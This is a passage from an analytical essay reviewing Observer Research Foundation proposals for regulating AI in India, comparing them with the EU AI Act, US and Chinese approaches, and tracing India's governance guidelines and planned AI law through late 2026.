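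Their larger claim is a "Washington effect", in which American companies dominate the industry and take their practices abroad, while other governments regulate lightly in the hope of growing their own AI companies. Siegmann and Anderljung called a Washington effect unlikely, but they meant by it the spread of strict American rules. Bradford's mechanism works only for strict rules, since a product that meets a high standard also meets a low one. Light regulation has to spread another way, through governments' fear of falling behind.

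Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler argue that India and Israel discuss European-style rules but settle for voluntary ethics under pressure from local technology firms. They concede that "regulatory lethargy" or a lack of motivation could explain this equally well. The EU itself may be a stronger example. Crum reports that American pressure and complaints from European companies and politicians led the Commission to consider pausing the Act in 2025. When the EU later passed a law postponing the high-risk duties, it cited late standards and compliance costs, so American pressure was at most part of the cause.

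### Safety and security

In a March 2025 Observer Research Foundation commentary on US-China rivalry, Yadav offered another way to compare governments by distinguishing AI safety from AI security. He defines safety as dealing with unintended harm from within a system, such as biased training data or outputs that do not match the system's purpose, and security as protecting systems from outsiders who want to exploit or misuse them. Hiring software that rejects women because past employers did has a safety problem, while a hacker changing applicants' scores is a security problem. Yadav would like governments to pursue both, but thinks security is quicker because they can enforce existing cybersecurity and data protection laws.

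Yadav classes the US and the UK as pro-security. Both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the UK then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK's technology secretary said the institute would not decide "what counts as bias or discrimination". Yadav calls the EU undecided. It had passed a law focused on safety, but at the Paris summit its leaders promised to reduce the regulatory burden on developers.

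The British case fits his definitions well, but the American one does not. Most of his evidence shows that the US government cares less about safety, not that it cares more about security. The director of the US AI Safety Institute left, and Trump's order made AI dominance the goal. Export controls on chips, his other main example, keep computing power from rivals but do little to protect AI systems from attack. The EU is also less torn between safety and security than he suggests, since the Act requires both checks for bias and cybersecurity for high-risk systems.

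Yadav warns that security can become an excuse for trade barriers. Western politicians called for bans on the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 over data security, although users can run it on their own computers without sending data to China.

### What ORF authors advised Washington

A month later, Yadav and Sarma (2025) answered a White House call for public comments with *U.S. AI Action Plan*, although Yadav had criticised the administration's turn away from safety. They suggested that the US AI Safety Institute promote self-regulation and, in some sectors, help replace legal requirements with voluntary standards. Stricter rules would remain for national security and critical infrastructure. They also proposed a light federal transparency duty requiring widely used models to put machine-readable watermarks in their output.

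Yadav and Sarma's advice on chips served their own region more directly. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued a framework that sorted countries into three tiers and limited exports of computing power to the middle tier, which included India and the UAE. Yadav and Sarma asked for higher limits for partners with good security and a route into the top tier. They argued that countries without one might turn to China. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

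By January 2026 the emphasis had changed. In *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Yadav and Heyes (2026) make ten proposals, several of them about energy, data centres and the workforce. They want Congress to pass a baseline federal law because executive orders can end with a presidency and state laws conflict. State legislators introduced 635 AI bills in 2024 and passed 99. The law they propose would still regulate lightly and would put the administration's industry-led approach into statute.

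On safety, however, Yadav and Heyes go well beyond the 2025 report. They want a new directorate within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and they want products to meet testing and certification standards before reaching the market. This is closer to the EU's conformity assessments than to self-regulation. Yadav co-wrote both reports, but neither explains the change. It may reflect Yadav and Heyes's view of safety as a selling point, since they argue that other countries will adopt American AI if they trust it.

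They also object to the way the administration's plan treats other countries as "markets to capture", and ask for trade agreements that protect partners from suddenly losing access to American AI. Both reports present easier access for countries like India as a way to preserve American leadership. That is sensible lobbying, but it makes the reports a poor guide to how strictly their authors think AI should be regulated.

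### The missing comparison with China

The Observer Research Foundation (ORF) has published far less about AI regulation in China than in the EU and the US, which are the focus of its main comparisons. Its index of pieces on AI regulation, whose latest entry dates from April 2025, has no title about China's generative AI rules, though an ORF author may have discussed them elsewhere.

Yadav mistakenly calls the EU Act the first legally binding framework for AI. China's Interim Measures, which Sun and Zeng describe in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* as the country's first binding regulation on generative AI, took effect a year before the Act entered into force. The Act can be called the first comprehensive law covering AI across sectors. Saran and colleagues also overlook China's role as a centre of regulation when they treat the US and China as centres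 of innovation and the EU as the centre of regulation.

When ORF authors do discuss China's influence on rules, they focus on diplomacy. Mayal (2026), in *China's Global Governance Initiatives*, argues that Beijing uses international organisations to spread "techno-authoritarian norms". Siegmann and Anderljung consider a "Beijing effect" more directly. They doubt that foreign companies will apply Chinese rules worldwide, because many already make separate products for China. They think it is more likely that Chinese firms will carry the rules abroad in their exports, or that governments with similar political aims will copy them.

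Those exports also test how far the EU's rules reach. Europeans can download open-weight models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Act requires summaries of training data, but AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. The Act does not seem to have delayed most Chinese developers' models, as Yadav predicted it would, or made those developers more open about their training data.

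## What ORF authors say India should adopt and avoid

In 2024, two groups of ORF authors proposed that India write its own AI rules, borrowing from the EU and the US without copying either. In May, Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler focused mainly on which problems India should tackle first. Saran and colleagues set out a plan in June for how regulators should respond as problems appear.

### The bandwagon effect

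Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler consider India and Israel strong in technology but weak in technology policy. They think both countries may have settled for voluntary ethics because of a "bandwagon effect", in which the EU sets the debate but local firms, which prefer the United States' light regulation, get their way. Their examples are a 2021 guide to responsible AI from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, and a December 2023 Israeli policy paper, which offered ethical guidelines, a knowledge centre and a steering committee but no legislation.

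Those examples show that both governments chose soft rules, but they provide little evidence of why. An episode cited for another purpose provides better evidence. On 1 March 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory requiring "significant platforms" to get government permission before releasing "untested AI platforms" to the public. Industry and legal experts objected strongly. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister at MeitY, issued clarifications and then promised a draft regulatory framework for around July. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement.

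A strict rule had collapsed within two weeks of meeting resistance from industry, much as the bandwagon thesis predicts. But Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler call the affair an "avoidable embarrassment" and say the ministry should put draft rules through several rounds of outside review before publishing them. This is sensible, though more consultation also gives technology firms more chances to weaken a rule. Elsewhere the authors ask for "top-down policies" because the interests of large technology companies may differ from local needs. They don't explain how the ministry could consult these companies without giving way to them.

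### Local priorities

The authors use the term "Mumbai and Tel Aviv effect" for an approach that starts from a country's own weaknesses. Their clearest example is election interference, which they think India and Israel should prioritize over real-time facial recognition by police, a pressing issue in Europe that may matter less elsewhere. Facial recognition is a poor choice for this contrast, since NITI Aayog published a paper in 2022 applying its responsible-AI principles to the technology.

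They also expect disinformation to do more economic damage in emerging markets, where financial and regulatory institutions are more fragile. Someone who took over a news outlet's account and falsely reported a terrorist attack could set off a stock market panic within minutes.

On security, they want both countries to use AI for defence and surveillance while guarding against cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and an arms race. This is the least detailed part of the report, because it names no particular safeguard. They are more specific on competition, where they want regulators to watch for large companies buying young firms in critical technologies in ways that suppress domestic competition. An example would be an American cloud company buying an Indian speech-recognition startup in order to close it.

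Their argument about language is the strongest. India and Israel will probably depend on foreign foundation models, which may work less well in Hebrew or India's many languages than in English. The same product can therefore be riskier in Hindi than in German. The authors warn that even "medium risk" algorithms can cause serious trouble in such languages. The EU AI Act has no medium class, but the warning is still a good reason not to copy any European list of risky uses unchanged.

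To deal with these problems, Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler suggest "selective beta testing", in which a limited group tries a product before its general release. They would combine this with "limited liability" for the companies that make and market AI, to give these companies a reason to examine their own products. The term seems to mean a restricted duty to compensate people for harm, rather than its company-law meaning of protecting shareholders from a firm's debts. They do not say what the restriction would be.

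They also want enforceable law alongside ethical principles, which they consider too vague to change how companies behave. Local law would set the priorities and requirements, and international technical standards would supply the detail. The rules would stay current as the standards bodies updated their work, but India would have little control over the timing. Late standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies that the authors recommend, helped to delay the EU's high-risk duties.

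### Moving Horizons

Saran and colleagues combine risk-based regulation with responsive regulation, a theory associated with the criminologist John Braithwaite. Under this theory, a regulator starts with support and persuasion and moves to sanctions when those fail.

ORF authors find risk classification insufficient by itself. Countries and industries tolerate different amounts of risk and interpret principles such as fairness differently. Some risk remains even after a company installs strong controls. Many harms also have no single source, because developers reuse biased datasets across models, and systems can pick up new faults from their users. In 2016, Microsoft had to shut down its chatbot Tay within a day after it began posting racist and antisemitic tweets. A regulator could have learned little from a pre-launch risk label about what users would teach it.

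Their framework has four components:

1. **Dynamic governance.** Regulators identify the problem and the people it affects, choose the department that should lead, and reorganise their own skills as AI changes.
2. **Mapping.** They classify risks by severity, cause and effect, and then assign responsibility and liability among the companies involved.
3. **Compliance and support.** Governments, businesses, users and academics agree on guidance, standards and reporting benchmarks, and revise them repeatedly.
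4. **Networked escalation.** A company first regulates itself. If that fails, an industry or professional body steps in, followed by the government regulator for the field. The last step is to shut the system down.

The second component is a risk classification, and it helps determine where escalation begins. Moving Horizons therefore keeps the EU's method but proposes that regulators repeat it continually. Regulators could then respond faster when people change how they use a product. However, the rules would be less predictable, since a startup could not look up its duties in a list and expect them to stay the same for several years.

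For new products, Saran and colleagues propose a three-stage process based on COVID-19 vaccine testing. A developer would first use a sandbox, a controlled environment supervised by a regulator, then test at population scale, and only then sell the product. One purpose would be to find out how a foreign foundation model behaves once local companies have built applications on it.

The comparison with vaccines is limited. A vaccine trial measures a defined outcome, such as infection, against a control group, and the manufacturer does not then change the formula every few weeks. For a chatbot, "population-scale testing" could be hard to distinguish from release. Saran and colleagues do not say who would decide whether a product had passed.

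Their proposed audits would partly address changes to AI systems after release. Auditors would examine the systems annually or at other regular intervals, as they do company accounts, using documentation that lets them trace how a system was built. The authors acknowledge that existing audit methods need standardising first. Otherwise, two auditors using different tests could reach opposite conclusions about the same hiring software.

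### Yadav's proposal for shared standards

Yadav addresses his recommendations to the EU rather than India. He wants the EU to form working groups with India and the UAE to align risk classes and redress, harmonise transparency standards, and make compliance tools compatible. He suggests building on the India–Middle East–Europe Economic Corridor, a planned trade and transport route.

Yadav thinks the EU, India and the UAE are closer to each other on responsible AI than to the US or UK. He points out that France and India co-hosted the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that France and the UAE signed investment agreements there. These are signs of good relations and shared commercial interests, but weak evidence that the three would agree on which uses of AI are too dangerous.

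India also had no national risk classes to align when Yadav wrote in July 2025, so alignment would probably have meant adopting Europe's. Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler had warned against letting Europe be the "sole decision-maker" on how to classify algorithms. A common format for technical documentation would be easier to start with. It would let a firm in Bengaluru prepare one file for both markets without requiring India to accept the EU's judgement of what is risky.

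### An illustration: false claims before an election

A hypothetical case shows how the proposals differ. A company in Lucknow runs a general-purpose Hindi chatbot built on an American model. Three weeks before a state election, the chatbot starts falsely telling users that they cannot vote without a particular identity card. The error is unintended, and thousands of people read it. The EU AI Act would not cover a service used only in India, so suppose India has copied the Act into its own law.

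| | Who must act | When | With what power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as copied | The chatbot's provider, and the American developer if its model poses systemic risk | Mostly before release; the developer must also keep managing risks afterwards | Authorities can fine companies that neglect their duties |
| Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler | The companies that make and market the chatbot | Testing before release, liability after the harm | Compensation, up to a limit the authors leave open |
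| Saran and colleagues | The company, then an industry body, then a government regulator | Testing before release, escalation once errors appear | Persuasion at first, shutdown at the end |

If India copied the Act, the chatbot would not be high-risk, because nobody intended it to influence voting. The provider's main duty would be to tell users that they are talking to a machine. If a political party had commissioned the chatbot to discourage its rivals' supporters from voting, the full high-risk duties would apply, and the ban on harmful manipulation might apply too. The developer's duty to manage systemic risks is broader, but a false claim about identity cards in one state might be too small to trigger it.

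Beta testing would have a fair chance of catching the error if the testers asked questions in Hindi about voting. Liability would work less well, because a voter who stayed at home has lost something without a market price, and a defeated candidate would struggle to prove how many votes they lost because of the chatbot. Any compensation would also come after the election.

Only Moving Horizons expressly provides for someone to switch off the chatbot before polling day. But three weeks is a short time to try self-regulation, an industry body and a regulator in turn. Saran and colleagues allow severity to affect the response, so a regulator could presumably skip the early steps, but they give no deadlines and do not mention appeals. Leaving out appeals is a serious omission, because a government that can shut down a chatbot for spreading falsehoods before an election could also shut down one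 that repeats embarrassing facts.

### Objections to the proposals

Neither report names a regulator, sets a threshold or estimates a cost. Short policy reports can reasonably leave some of this to legislators. The omission is a bigger problem for Moving Horizons, because a regulator who is supposed to escalate needs to know when. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations may be crude, but a company can calculate whether its model exceeds that number.

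Escalation also depends on companies believing that the state will carry out its threats. Saran and colleagues argue that a visible ability to escalate makes companies more cooperative. MeitY's retreat in March 2024 probably had the opposite effect. Drawing partly on Braithwaite's work on developing economies, they also suggest using industry bodies for the early steps. This would save the government staff and money, but an industry body would have to discipline its own members, and the later steps would still require officials who understand the technology.

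Sanyal, Sharma and Dudani (2024) raise a more basic objection in *A Complex Adaptive System Framework to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, where they argue that nobody can reliably classify AI risks in advance. They compare AI to a financial market, in which many parts react to each other and a small change can have large, unexpected effects. A system that is low-risk today may become high-risk when people find a new use for it. Sanjeev Sanyal is a member of the Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister, though the paper states that neither the council nor the government endorses its contents.

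They propose partitions between AI systems to stop failures from spreading, manual overrides, algorithms open to outside auditors, incident reports with predefined liability, and a specialist regulator with a national register of algorithms. Their model is the stock exchange, where trading stops automatically if an index moves too far. In the Lucknow case, an equivalent rule might suspend all answers about voting once the error rate passed a fixed level.

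This is more concrete than either ORF report, and it counts against the mapping stage of Moving Horizons as well as the EU's tiers. But Sanyal and colleagues also need classification. They want human oversight for "high-risk applications" and overrides in critical infrastructure, which requires someone to decide in advance which systems qualify. Their argument works better as a reason to keep revising the categories.

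In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) wants India to stay closer to Europe's approach. Pattanaik recommends borrowing the Act's risk-based design, learning from Europe's mistakes and building on India's public digital infrastructure, and argues that an Indian law should hold the state to the same standard as business. The ORF reports discuss the state's own use of AI much less. In their section on security, Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler treat surveillance mainly as a capability to use, with safeguards they don't define.

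### What India did

MeitY appointed a drafting committee in July 2025, a year after the framework Chandrasekhar had promised was due, and published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) that November. The committee based them on seven principles, including "innovation over restraint", which prioritizes responsible innovation over caution when other things are equal.

According to the Press Information Bureau's official summary, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), the committee concluded that existing laws could deal with many AI risks. For the short term, it recommended voluntary measures, a review of legal gaps and an India-specific risk classification. For the medium term, it recommended a national database of AI incidents, regulatory sandboxes and any necessary amendments to existing laws, and for the long term, new laws. It also proposed a cross-government coordinating group,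 an expert committee to advise that group and more resources for the AI Safety Institute.

Several of these measures resemble the ORF proposals. The committee wanted liability to depend on a company's function, the level of risk and the care the company had taken, which is a fuller version of Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler's idea. The sandboxes match the first stage of testing in Moving Horizons, and the incident database is just as close to Sanyal and colleagues' proposal. On language, the committee favoured local datasets and culturally representative models, and the government's AIKosh platform already hosted more than 9,500 datasets by February 2026. These similarities are not evidence that ORF influenced the committee, since sandboxes and graded liability were common ideas by then.

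The differences are clearer. The guidelines create no power to shut a system down and do not require testing before release. In December 2025 the government confirmed that they add no statutory audits, appeals or oversight bodies, and that India did not need a general AI law at that stage (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Existing regulators would remain responsible for their own sectors, so there would be no specialist regulator of the kind Sanyal and colleagues wanted. For the time being, India had chosen roughly the mixture of ethical principles and voluntary measures that Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler had criticised.

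The first binding rules covered synthetic content. In February 2026, the government amended its IT rules to make online platforms remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). This deadline is much faster than anything in the ORF proposals, and it suits a fake video spreading on social media. It would do less about the chatbot in Lucknow, which could repeat its false claim to the next user after a platform had removed a copy of the first answer.

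The government then changed its mind about a general law. In July 2026, S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said India was working on "a well-calibrated set of rules" and studying American and European approaches, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). He noted that even the US now regulated access to some frontier models. On 8 October, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, promised a consultation paper within a month, covering safety, deepfakes, cybersecurity and psychological harm. He still wanted industry to take "the primary responsibility".

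Two weeks later, Vaishnaw said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported that he neither set out draft obligations nor explained what had prompted the change. Publishing a paper for comment before drafting rules is close to what Luthra and Shwartz Altshuler recommended after the failed advisory. But the month passed without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported the ministry's explanation that the technology had changed while officials were preparing to regulate it. Moving Horizons was meant to address the same difficulty.
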